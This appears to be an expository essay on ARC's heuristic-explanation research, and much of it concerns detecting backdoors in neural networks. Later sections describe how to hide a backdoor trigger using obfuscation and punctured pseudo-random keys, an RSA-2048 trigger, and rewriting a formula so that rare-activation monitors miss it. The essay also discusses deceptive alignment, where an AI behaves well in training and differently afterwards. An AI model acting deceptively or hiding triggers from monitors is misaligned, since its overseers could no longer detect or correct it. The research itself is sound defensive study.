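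Selection for luck still causes trouble, because an estimator whose advice covers only structure is now less accurate than sampling at every budget from about 50 runs to about 800. The advice identifies the ten bits that matter, and the estimator assumes a half for every case it has not run. After 100 runs its estimate is about 0.507, while the sampler's is 0.575, give or take 0.05. More structural advice would not help, since there is no more structure to describe. The selected function is as irregular as the rejected ones and simply has 77 more ones than expected.

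The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) solution is to include in the advice a record of what training selected. An explaining algorithm that runs alongside training has access to the million draws and can record that training kept the highest. The estimator then starts from 0.575 instead of 0.5, and will usually be right to within half a percentage point without running the function. However, it has to accept the record without proof. ARC acknowledges that the explaining algorithm has no short way to demonstrate that a function is lucky and can only assert it.

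This departs from the circuit conjecture, where the verifier V has to reject nearly all random circuits whatever advice it receives. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) defends the change on the grounds that developers would build the explaining algorithm themselves and want it to be accurate on average over the randomness in training. If it is, the estimator does not need to be able to catch a false report. ARC also says the advice should leave out randomness that arose by accident, like the circuit's 49%, and include randomness that is there because training selected for it.

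ARC has considered requiring checkable advice, but the estimator would then need far more time. Suppose a sampler gets m runs of a function with N distinct cases, and a single output has variance σ². The sampler's squared error is σ²/m. Selection has shifted the average by 4.8 of its standard deviations, so the squared shift is about 23σ²/N. If N is larger than 23m, the shift is smaller than the sampler's error and the estimator can ignore it. Otherwise, the estimator can run every case in at most 23 times the sampler's time, so that much time is always enough.

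The allowance grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits of selection, which was 20 here. For a network selected from all possible settings of its parameters, the allowance would be roughly as large as the number of bits in those parameters. ARC does not expect an allowance that large to be feasible for a real network.

Training could accumulate much more luck than a blind search if it can improve the parts of a network separately. A blind search has to double its number of draws for each extra bit of selection, so it would need about 2¹⁰²⁴ draws to find a function that returns 1 in all 1,024 cases. Choosing the luckier of two versions for each of a million parts takes only two million trials and yields a million bits of selection. Advice that recorded all those choices would be a million bits long. A list of parameters cannot hold more bits of selection than it has bits, which is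 one reason to allow advice as long as the network itself.

### Telling structure from residue

The structure in each example so far has been obvious, but in a trained network it will not be. The Alignment Research Center's current best guess is that structure should be described as some form of compression, an approach that draws on two ideas from the theory of computation.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on some fixed general-purpose computer. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity. A random string has a complexity about equal to its length, because no program that outputs it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. Anything strange about a string lowers its complexity. For example, the lucky function's outputs form a table of 1,024 bits. Only about 2¹⁰⁰⁴ such tables contain 589 or more ones, so one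 can specify the table by its position in a list of them, using 1,004 bits plus a short description of the list. The position is 20 bits shorter than the table, which matches the 20 bits of surprise.

Complexity alone does not separate structure from randomness, though. A random string has the highest possible complexity, yet "it's random" covers everything worth knowing about it. Sophistication separates the two by splitting a string's description into a program that specifies a set containing the string and the bits needed to pick the string out of that set. It is the length of the shortest such program for which the remaining bits look random. For a random string, the program is very short because it only has to specify the set of all strings of that length. The program is also very short for a string of zeros, where the set contains only that string. Only a string that follows many separate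 rules has high sophistication.

A split of this kind sorts the two averages correctly between structure and residue. Recording how many ones a table of 1,024 outputs contains takes about ten bits. For the lucky function, this record shortens the rest of the description by about 22 bits, so it belongs with the structure. For the circuit with 502 ones, it saves fewer than six bits, which is less than the record itself takes, so the 49% stays in the residue. However, the record only describes the luck and gives no reason for it.

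Both measures ignore running time. The Alignment Research Center's example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and had no training data. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce every weight in the network. By either measure, that program would be a complete description of AlphaZero's structure. But running it means repeating the training, so an estimator that has time for only a few runs of the finished network can't use it.

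Something with a simple explanation can also look random. A short program generates the digits of π, yet they look random to anyone who does not recognise them. What counts as residue therefore depends on how much time the observer has.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s tentative answer is to use a series of descriptions as the advice. The first would be the short program that takes as long to run as training, and each later one would be a longer program that runs faster. ARC calls its ideas in this area half-baked and says it does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It adds that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a huge red flag.

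In a more definite proposal, the advice is a shorter version of the program. Suppose ARC had an estimator that worked without advice on every program that can't be shortened much into a version that unpacks quickly. For any other program, the estimator would take such a shorter version as advice, unpack it to check that it produces the original program, and then analyse the shorter version instead. Unlike a report of luck, this advice can be checked. The proposal depends on the unproved intuition that any structure capable of misleading an estimator also allows a shorter description that unpacks quickly.

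### An estimator with a budget

ARC's 2025 matching sampling principle separates structure from residue within the estimator. ARC's earlier estimator, G(X|π), takes a quantity X and advice π, and the principle adds a limit on running time. In 2025 ARC set this limit through a tolerance for error, with a smaller tolerance allowing a longer run. In 2026 it expressed the same idea as a computing budget m, giving G_m(X|π). The advice covers what the network has learned, and the estimator works out unstructured detail by computing for longer. Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC wants to capture all the learned structure in a model, but expects the model's behaviour to contain an exponential amount of unstructured detail, which algorithms should resolve more finely as they use more compute.

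For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes that a single π of about the same size will be enough to answer typical questions about the network. The same π has to work for many questions, because a π for only one question could just contain the answer, leaving the estimator nothing to compute.

The formal version of the matching sampling principle prevents this by giving the network M two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. The context sets the question, which is what M returns on average over x. For every network, there must be advice no longer than some fixed multiple of the parameters, such that for every budget m

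E_c[(G_m − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/m) · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over random contexts. The right side is the error a sampler would make with m runs. The estimator must be mechanistic and may take only about as long as those m runs.

The guarantee is an average over contexts, so it does not cover a question that somebody has picked out. ARC's rule of thumb is that a question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice, the same ratio as for lucky functions. Searching through 2²⁰ questions for the one with the most misleading answer applies 20 bits of selection, which may take 20 bits of advice to undo. This affects ARC's plans because ARC intends to train networks to lower an estimate of how often they fail. Such training also favours networks whose failures the estimate misses, so the estimate needs more advice as training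 continues.

### Does this answer the sceptic?

ARC has conceded that some behaviours hold for no reason. There is no reason for the circuit's 49%, and the only reason for the lucky function's 57.5% is that training selected for a high average. ARC replies that such facts do no harm, because an estimator can handle them with no more compute than a sampler needs. The claim that every behaviour has an explanation has thus narrowed to the claim that all structure can be explained.

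The change is smaller than it looks, because ARC only ever promised to explain what goes beyond chance. But the narrower claim would be trivial on its own, since structure here means whatever advice can describe. It has content because the inequality must hold for every network, which rules out any behaviour that sampling can detect but that an estimator can neither deduce from its advice nor calculate within its compute limit.

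The concession also limits what ARC can offer on safety. Suppose a network fails whenever some thoroughly scrambled 60-bit quantity inside it is all zeros. Given advice that describes this trigger, the estimator will put the chance of failure at 2⁻⁶⁰, which no practical amount of sampling could establish. But the estimator cannot predict which inputs will cause the failure, so the only way to find out whether a particular input does is to run the network on it.

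A lucky function cannot be a counterexample to the new claim, because the luck can be described in the advice. A counterexample needs more coincidences than could be described in advice of roughly the same length as the network's parameters. Suppose a network has only 1,000 bits of parameters and a million possible contexts. In each context it returns 1 on either 60% or 40% of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, with no visible pattern to which contexts have which percentage. A hundred samples from a context are nearly always enough to tell. Advice of a few thousand bits cannot list the percentages for a million contexts, so the estimator has to work each one out from the network. An estimator that always answered 0.5 would make about twice the sampler's error. If no advice of that length could help the estimator do better in the time that a hundred runs take, the matching sampling principle would be false.

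ARC expects that no such network exists, and its evidence is again historical. Christiano argues that when computational experiments have given surprising results, people have in essentially every case come to understand them well enough for their analysis to roughly match what happened. This record is impressive but may be biased, because researchers choose problems they hope to understand and have less reason to write about a numerical oddity that never made sense.

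As with the circuit conjecture, a refutation would have to show that no suitable advice exists. Someone could also dispute whether a given estimator was mechanistic. Game-playing programs offer a more practical test. According to *Returning to ARC*, an explanation of a chess program should let us predict how often the program wins from a given position, with less computation than playing out the games. Chess has exact rules, so a failure could not be due to unknown facts about the outside world. But it could still mean either that no explanation exists or that nobody has found it. In some cases from cryptography, the second is certain. For example, a pseudo-random function looks like pure residue to anyone without its key.

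## Can cryptography hide the explanation?

A pseudo-random function takes an input and a secret key, and anyone who has both can compute the output quickly. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell the outputs from coin flips, even for inputs they choose. Cryptographers believe that the AES cipher, a standard way of encrypting data, behaves like this. Suppose Alice encrypts each of the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 with a 128-bit AES key and writes down the first bit of each result. Alice can use the key to compute the next bit, but Bob, who has only the list, can do no better than guess.

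Alice's list has a short explanation. The list contains a million bits of surprise. The 128-bit key and a program for AES, which needs a few tens of thousands of bits at most, together account for all of it. Bob could in principle find the key by trying every possibility, but at a trillion keys a second this would take about 10¹⁹ years.

If a network uses such outputs only as a source of random bits, an estimator can treat them as coin flips and get the averages right. This can fail when the network's average behaviour depends on the key. But the network must contain the key in some form to compute the function, so an analyst who can read the weights could look for it. Hiding the key from that analyst requires an additional technique.

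### Scrambling a whole program

Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program into a scrambled form that gives the same output for every input. Suppose one program computes (x + 1)² and another computes x² + 2x + 1, padded to the same length. They give the same outputs but take different steps. If the obfuscator is secure, no efficient analyst given one of the scrambled programs can tell which original it came from. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai that relies on well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard to solve.

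A neural network can run a scrambled program. For inputs of 0 and 1, a unit that outputs a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative, computes AND, and a unit that outputs 1 − a computes NOT. Any program with a fixed running time can be built from these gates, so someone could translate the scrambled program into weights one gate at a time. The translation is mechanical, so the weights reveal nothing about the original program that the scrambled version doesn't already reveal.

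Suppose an analyst receives weights made from one of the two squaring programs. Any efficient procedure she applies must be about equally likely to give a particular result for either program, because otherwise she could use it to tell them apart. This holds whether the result is a diagram of the network's parts or advice for an estimator. Her analysis can therefore depend on which function the network computes, but not on how the network computes it, which is what a heuristic explanation describes.

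The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the consequence a little more strongly, saying that an observer can learn nothing about the original program beyond its input-output behaviour. The definition covers only pairs of programs that compute the same function. It does not guarantee that a particular key stays hidden. That requires a more specific construction, such as the one in ARC's backdoor theorem.

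### Hidden keys and missing explanations

Whoever scrambled the network can still explain it in full by giving the original program and the random bits that the obfuscator used. A verifier can rerun the obfuscator with those bits and check that it produces the same weights. If a short random seed generates the bits, the explanation can be much shorter than the weights. It then resembles the advice in ARC's compression proposal, which is a shorter version of a program that can be unpacked quickly.

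Behaviour that a hidden key explains can look the same as behaviour that has no explanation. The imagined network with a million contexts, each with an average of 60% or 40% in no visible pattern, was a counterexample only if no short advice could help. Suppose instead that a larger network runs a scrambled program, in which a pseudo-random function chooses the percentage for each context. Sampling would show the same irregular mixture of 60s and 40s, but a 128-bit key would account for all of them.

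An estimator can calculate the percentage for any context if it receives the key as advice, but it has no known efficient way to do so from the finished weights alone. Without the key, it has to answer 50% every time because it isn't allowed to extrapolate from samples, so it is less accurate than a sampler with a hundred runs. The hidden key therefore counts only against the claim that someone can find the explanation with a feasible amount of computation.

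This also makes a failed search hard to interpret. Someone who has studied a network for years and found no explanation cannot tell whether none exists or whether there is one that depends on a key they don't have.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes finding explanations as a natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plan. Christiano had intuitive reasons to expect that ARC could define explanations and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happened for the reasons an explanation gives, but no simple reason to expect that it could find explanations.

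### A game between an attacker and a defender

ARC's theory paper studies hidden behaviour through backdoors. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger, and almost the same on other inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the finished model will reveal. ARC therefore gives the defender an easier task. The defender receives a model and one input, and only has to decide whether that input is the trigger.

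The game uses a class of functions that return 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to a certain size, and has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
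4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function, and the attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The trigger x* is chosen after f but before f*, so the attacker cannot tailor f to it. This order matters. Suppose the class contains the functions that return 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could choose an f that returns 1 only at x* and an f* that returns 1 only at some other random point. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then almost always see a function that returns 1 at one random point, together with an unrelated input on which it returns 0, and could only guess which case it was.

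### Unlimited computation favours the defender

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension d of the class, a measure of its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues prove that the lowest probability of losing that the defender can achieve is proportional to dε, capped at one half, which the defender can achieve by guessing.

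The defender tries to relearn the original function. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and labels them with the function it received. A learning algorithm uses these examples to predict what the original function would return on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and flags the input if the majority prediction differs from the output of the function it received.

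Each batch must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, but large enough for learning to work. For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, a batch has 200,000 examples, and at least four batches in five contain no altered input. With enough votes, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. If ε is as large as 1/d, the strategy fails because the attacker can take d inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible and alter the output on one of them. The outputs on the other inputs provide no evidence about the original output.

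According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension d of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. Any sign that training has ended is then a kind of trigger. If such a system differed from a well-behaved one on a fraction of inputs much larger than 1/d, and the number of training examples grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the difference would show up often enough for training to remove it. Any difference that survived training would then be rare enough for the defender to win.

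But this defence is unlikely to carry over from the game to deceptive alignment, as ARC acknowledges. The exact learning algorithm takes exponential time, and a practical substitute would be another round of training, which could produce the same deceptive behaviour. The defence also depends on the trigger being random, but a deceptive system's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about whether it was still in training.

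### Limited computation favours the attacker

A realistic defender has to finish in polynomial time. If the class is efficiently learnable, the relearning strategy still works within this limit. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is about as expressive as neural networks, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can beat guessing by more than a negligible amount.

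The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying two large primes appears to be. From any one-way function, cryptographers can build a pseudo-random function whose key the owner can "puncture" at a chosen input. The punctured key computes the function at every other input, but to someone who has only that key, the correct output at the chosen input looks random.

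The attacker's original function is a scrambled program that computes this pseudo-random function with a random key K. After the trigger is picked at random, the attacker punctures K at that input. The attacker then writes a second program that stores the opposite of the correct bit for the trigger and uses the punctured key on every other input. The attacker scrambles this program too. The two functions differ only on the trigger, which is one of 2ⁿ inputs.

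An efficient defender cannot tell the scrambled original from the scrambled backdoored program, because it cannot tell either from a scrambled third program. This third program is identical to the backdoored one except that it stores the correct bit. It computes the same function as the original, so no efficient defender can distinguish the two once they are scrambled. It differs from the backdoored program only in the stored bit, and someone with only the punctured key cannot tell the correct bit from the wrong one. Scrambling the program does not make the bits easier to tell apart, since the defender could have scrambled it too.

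The backdoored function still has a short explanation: it computes the pseudo-random function with key K everywhere except at x*. A defender who had K would only need to compute the correct output and compare it with the actual one. A defender who could efficiently extract K from the original circuit would therefore win the game, so the theorem rules that out too.

The theorem directly threatens one of ARC's two uses for explanations, flagging outputs that arise for an unusual reason, because the defender has to judge a single input. It matters much less for the other use, estimating averages, because the averages of f and f* differ by at most 2⁻ⁿ, which is too little for any practical amount of sampling to detect. The network with a million hidden percentages is a better test of estimation, because sampling there would reveal what the estimator misses.

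Hiding a backdoor is much harder when the class is too simple to support obfuscation. A decision tree classifies an input by reading one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. The defender can count the bits the tree read from a suspicious input and flag the input if there were too many. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are random, and f and the backdoored tree f* may differ on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. Let a and b be the numbers of bits that f and f* read from the trigger. Every input that agrees with the trigger on those bits also gets different answers from the two trees. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total, so a + b must be at least 40. But f reads 20 or more bits on fewer than one random input in a thousand, so f* almost certainly reads more than 20 bits of the trigger.

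This defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, and it never runs the tree on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it relies on how the function computes its answer. They consider mechanistic defences more promising against deceptive alignment than relearning, although they have few examples. This one works because the steps of a decision tree are visible, and obfuscation would hide them.

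### A trigger in plain view

Sometimes the explanation is easy to read, but the input that triggers the behaviour is hard to find. ARC's example is a model that behaves well until it is given the factors of RSA-2048, and then acts catastrophically. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes that was published as a challenge, and nobody is known to have factored it. The factors don't need to be stored in the model. It only has to multiply any two numbers in its input and compare the result with RSA-2048, which can be stored openly in its weights.

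An analyst who read those weights would understand the behaviour completely but could not produce an input that triggers it. Methods for finding rare failures usually search for inputs that cause them, and the Alignment Research Center warns that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly. Here, finding such an input means solving a problem that specialists have failed to solve. Random testing would almost certainly fail too, because the probability that two random numbers of the right length are the factors is below 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

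A heuristic estimator could easily output that tiny probability, but the estimate would be of little use, because the factors may become public one day and a model in use then could encounter them repeatedly. Training the model to lower its estimated failure rate on random inputs would not help either, because a probability below 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ has practically no influence on training.

The Alignment Research Center concludes that its methods must handle input distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. "Two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048" describes such a distribution in one line, but sampling from it would require factoring the number. An estimator could still infer that the model's check always succeeds on these inputs, and therefore that the model always fails catastrophically on them. Developers could use that estimate to train the behaviour out of the model without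 knowing the factors.

Part of the difficulty remains, because the right distribution still has to be found. ARC plans to train the distribution to raise the estimated failure rate while training the model to lower it. When RSA-2048 is stored openly in the weights, we can at least see what this search should find. But if the model's check were part of a scrambled program, the search might have nothing to guide it.

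The estimator could also underestimate the danger if the model checks the factors in several ways. Suppose it runs ten checks, each of which succeeds on one input in a thousand. If the estimator assumes the checks are independent, it calculates a probability of 10⁻³⁰ that all ten succeed. But genuine factors pass all ten, so the explanation has to include this common cause.

### Would ordinary training hide anything?

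The Alignment Research Center concedes that if someone could adversarially obfuscate a network's weights, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. It proposes to avoid this problem by watching training and recording structure as it forms. The backdoor theorem gives this approach some support, because the attacker has the full key while building the backdoor, and a defender who saw the key then could easily defeat the backdoor.

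A simpler reply is that ordinary training does not obfuscate networks. ARC agrees that training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as a scrambled, punctured pseudo-random function. Training changes weights in small steps that mostly reduce the loss, but such a program is useless until nearly every part is in place. A backdoor that affects one input in 2ⁿ also has practically no effect on the loss, so training would not favour it.

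This reply is convincing about the exact construction, but it isn't enough for ARC, which looks for methods that work in the worst case. Weights can also be changed by hand after training. Christiano and colleagues point to earlier work in which researchers inserted backdoors into trained networks this way.

ARC also thinks it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, and notes that most networks remain largely opaque to the people who study them. This opacity is only weak evidence that an explanation can't be found. ARC never expected people to understand its explanations, so an algorithm might still be able to explain a network that people can't understand.

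A small logical formula shows more directly how a mechanism can be hidden without cryptography. Let f return 1 when the last two of n input bits are both 1. Let f* return 1 in those cases and also when the first n − 1 bits are all 1. The two differ only on the input where every bit except the last is 1. Written in the obvious way, f* contains a part that checks whether the first n − 1 bits are all 1. With 50 bits, that part activates on average for one in 2⁴⁹ random inputs, so a monitor for rare activity would catch the trigger.

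Thomas Read used only ordinary rules of logic to rewrite f* so that every gate receives every possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A monitor that checks each gate separately then detects nothing unusual, even on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence might rewrite the formula before analysing it. This would work here, since the obvious form exposes the backdoor, but in other cases the defence would need a way to find a form that exposes it.

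ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from arithmetic, where nobody set out to hide anything. Fermat's test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random smaller number a and seeing whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Primes always pass. Most other numbers fail after a few choices of a, but some, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 561 − 1 = 560.

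A network that had learned Fermat's test would therefore treat 561 as a prime. It would follow the same visible steps for 561 as for actual primes, although 561 passes the test for a different reason. A better test, Rabin–Miller, distinguishes 561 from a prime. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ or 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 2²⁸⁰ is the square of 2¹⁴⁰, 67² also leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers with remainder 1 or 560 could have such a square, so 561 is not prime.

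The better test is short and fast, but there is no obvious way to derive it automatically from Fermat's. Mathematicians used Fermat's test for a long time before they found a reliable and efficient alternative in the 1970s. Similarly, an algorithm that had to explain a network containing Fermat's test could have no efficient way to find a short explanation, even though one exists.

When Christiano wrote about this example, he knew of no case in which two clearly distinct mechanisms could produce the same output and no efficient test could tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that the claim that such a test always exists has a formal version that is both true and strong enough for ARC's purposes. Failure to find counterexamples is weak evidence for the claim because it covers every possible circuit. Even if the claim is true, a search alongside training would still have to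 find the test. How often that problem arises depends on which computations gradient descent, the usual training method, learns.

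## Do trained networks learn computations of this kind?

Theory gives good reason to think that gradient descent will not find a pseudo-random function from examples alone. Suppose someone trains a network on a million AES outputs that share one secret key, and the network then guesses the first bit of new outputs correctly 60% of the time. If it were trained on a million coin flips instead, it would guess new flips correctly only half the time. Training a network would therefore distinguish AES from coin flips, which cryptographers believe no efficient method can do. The argument covers every efficient learning method and every network design. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) traces it to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work and notes that it holds even if the learner can choose the inputs.

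A few hundred bits of AES output almost certainly fit only one 128-bit key, so lack of data is not the obstacle to learning. Network size isn't the obstacle either. The survey cites a proof by Naor and Reingold that, if factoring certain numbers is hard, pseudo-random functions can be computed by circuits only five layers deep, whose gates output 1 when most of their inputs are 1, much like simple artificial neurons. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes how to set a transformer's weights directly so that it computes SHA-2, a standard family of hash functions.

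A function can also be hard to learn even when its explanation is very short. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) studies a single unit whose output rises and falls periodically with a weighted sum of its inputs, so a list of its weights explains it completely. If the training labels contain slight noise, no efficient algorithm can learn such units in general, assuming certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers.

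### Ciphers and hash functions

Experiments on ciphers agree with the theory. In *Limitations of the Use of Neural Networks in Black Box Cryptanalysis*, Bellini, Hambitzer and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on random functions of seven bits. When only three of the bits mattered, about 35 examples were enough for perfect predictions on the other inputs. When six mattered, the networks needed about 113 of the 128 possible inputs. When all seven mattered, they never became reliable on inputs outside the training set.

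A cipher mixes its input in several rounds. After two of the ten rounds of AES-128, each output bit depends on 32 of the 128 input bits, and Bellini and colleagues estimate that a network would need about 2⁶⁴ examples to predict one such bit with 95% accuracy. They tested their reasoning on a toy version of AES, in which each output bit depends on 12 of 48 input bits after two rounds. With 2²⁴ examples, about 17 million, a network predicted one output bit with 99.6% accuracy. Twelve bits have only 4,096 possible combinations, so the network presumably needed most of the data to find which bits matter. An explanation could name those bits and list the output for each of the 4,096 combinations, much as ARC would explain its circuit that depends on ten bits.

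Networks have had more success at telling the output of a shortened cipher from random data. Gerault's *AI VS Cryptanalysts* gives results for Speck, a small cipher with 22 rounds. The network receives two encrypted messages and has to decide whether the originals differed in one particular way. It is right 91% of the time after five rounds of encryption, 79% after six, 62% after seven and 51% after eight, which is hardly better than guessing.

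A network that receives only the difference between the two encrypted messages scores 90%, 75% and 58% after five, six and seven rounds. The full network therefore relies mostly on statistics of differences, which cryptographers already used in attacks. Researchers traced part of the full network's remaining advantage to differences one or two rounds before the end, but did not establish its exact form.

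No network is known to have gone much further. According to a review, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), networks have reached 11 rounds of Speck and 13 of Simon, a related cipher with at least 32 rounds, when the attacker sees encryptions under related keys. *A Machine Learning-Based Framework for Assessing Cryptographic Indistinguishability of Lightweight Block Ciphers* (2024) found that models did no better than guessing on ciphers of this type, except on pairs of messages they had seen in training.

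The theorem does not strictly apply to a published hash function, which has no secret key, but the results are similar. *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds* (2019) describes networks that learned to work backwards from a hash to the message, but only for versions of MD5 and the SHA functions with few rounds. In *Can Transformers Compute Hash of a String?*, an informal experiment, naxalpha trained a transformer on examples of MD5. A model 16 times larger than the first had still not converged after 50,000 steps. One informal failure is weak evidence, but it is what the theory would suggest.

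### Parities and modular arithmetic

Gradient descent can learn some functions even though the learner gets almost no information about them until it has found exactly the right inputs. One example is sparse parity, where the output indicates whether the number of 1s among k particular bits is odd, and the learner isn't told which k of the n input bits matter. Knowing all but one of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the output. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets of bits, and with k = 10 there are about ten billion.

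*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) found that various networks learn sparse parities with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. On small problems this took roughly n^O(k) steps, close to a known lower limit for a broad class of methods. Accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then rose abruptly. During the flat period, the gradient was already strengthening the weights on the correct bits, with no visible effect on the loss. A list of k positions is enough to explain the trained network, and an algorithm that monitored the weights could in principle have identified those positions before the network's performance improved.

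Ordinary training fails to learn the parity of a random half of n input bits, because the gradient is nearly the same whichever half is chosen. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) argues, however, that gradient descent could probably learn these parities from carefully designed starting weights. Parities have an algebraic weakness, since each example is a linear equation in the unknown positions and about n examples are enough to solve for them. No choice of starting weights would let gradient descent learn a secure pseudo-random function, unless the weights already contained information about the key.

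Modular addition is the best-known case in which researchers trained a network and then worked out how it did its task. The network receives two numbers below a prime p and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by p. It memorises its training examples early and starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. In 2023, Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. worked out how the trained network computes its answers. It represents each number as an angle on several circles, with the angle increasing at a different rate on each, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Clock arithmetic works the same way: eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

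Multiplication seemed to lack such an explanation. In 2024 Doshi and colleagues derived a solution that needed every possible rotation speed, and Furuta and colleagues found the same dense pattern in trained transformers. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the density came from the method of analysis, because the earlier work had arranged the numbers in their usual order, which suits addition rather than multiplication.

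Multiplication becomes addition when each number is written as a power. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves remainder 5. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few speeds remained and the neurons fell into clear groups, so the network was adding exponents on a clock.

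This supports the claim that explanations exist, since a pattern that looked irregular in 2024 had a simple explanation by 2026. But it also suggests they can be hard to find, because people who knew the relevant number theory took about two years to try the right description of a very small network. The exponents are easy to tabulate for a small prime, but calculating them for primes of several hundred digits is a standard hard problem in cryptography.

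Since 2023, researchers have also sought one account that covers many networks. Networks trained on modular addition can differ in their details, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that they all use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders. Among whole numbers below 91, for example, only 10 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

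### Pseudo-random number generators

Most software that needs random-looking numbers uses fast generators that are not designed to resist attack. One of these, the linear congruential generator, multiplies the previous number by a, adds c and keeps the remainder modulo m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 8, starting from 0, it produces 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1 and then repeats. The sequence looks irregular, but even and odd numbers alternate, and the remainders modulo 4 repeat every four steps. In general, when m is a power of two, the lowest k bits repeat every 2ᵏ steps.

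Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers to continue such sequences for values of a and c that were not in the training data. For m = 2,048, a single layer with one attention head was enough, after training on 100,000 sequences. (An attention head is the part of a transformer that selects which earlier items to use.)

The network had learned to use the repeating bits. Its internal representation grouped numbers by their remainders modulo 2, 4 and higher powers of two. The attention head drew mainly on the number 2ᵏ places back, for the largest k that the preceding sequence allowed, and the network could copy the lowest k bits from that number. Weaker connections to other positions helped it predict the remaining bits. To check this, Tao and colleagues removed every connection except the strongest at each position. The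 network still copied the low bits correctly but could no longer predict the high ones.

When the modulus was also new to the network, the network needed at least three layers. In these networks, individual heads grouped numbers by their remainders modulo particular primes. Removing the head that dealt with 7 left the network unable to work out the part of the answer that depends on 7, but it still did better than chance on the parts that depend on 2 and 3. Another head picked out the largest number so far as an estimate of the modulus. When the researchers replaced its output with output from a sequence with modulus 1,024, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024. These interventions are stronger evidence than a pattern in a plot, but Tao and colleagues write that the detailed mechanism for computing the higher digits "remains unclear".

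The method also worked at larger scales. With a fixed modulus of 2³², a two-layer network reached perfect test accuracy after about 22 hours of training on four graphics processors. With unfamiliar moduli, the method worked for moduli up to 2¹⁶, after 85 hours of training on a single newer processor.

Permuted congruential generators use the same recurrence but hide its state by shifting, combining and rotating the bits and outputting only some of them. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained networks on these generators with moduli from 2¹⁴ to 2²². For the largest modulus, they used a network with 52 million parameters and trained it on more than five billion numbers. Its accuracy passed 90% only after about 1,024 outputs of a new sequence, which is half the square root of the modulus.

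Above a certain modulus, networks needed to be trained on a smaller modulus first. At a modulus of 2²⁰, a network that Tao and Barkeshli trained from random weights was stuck at 4% accuracy when its training budget ran out, but one they had first trained on a smaller modulus learned the task within the same budget. NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses a permuted generator with a 128-bit state by default. If the square-root trend continued to that size, a network would need to be given about 2⁶³ outputs, so the result does not threaten such generators in practice.

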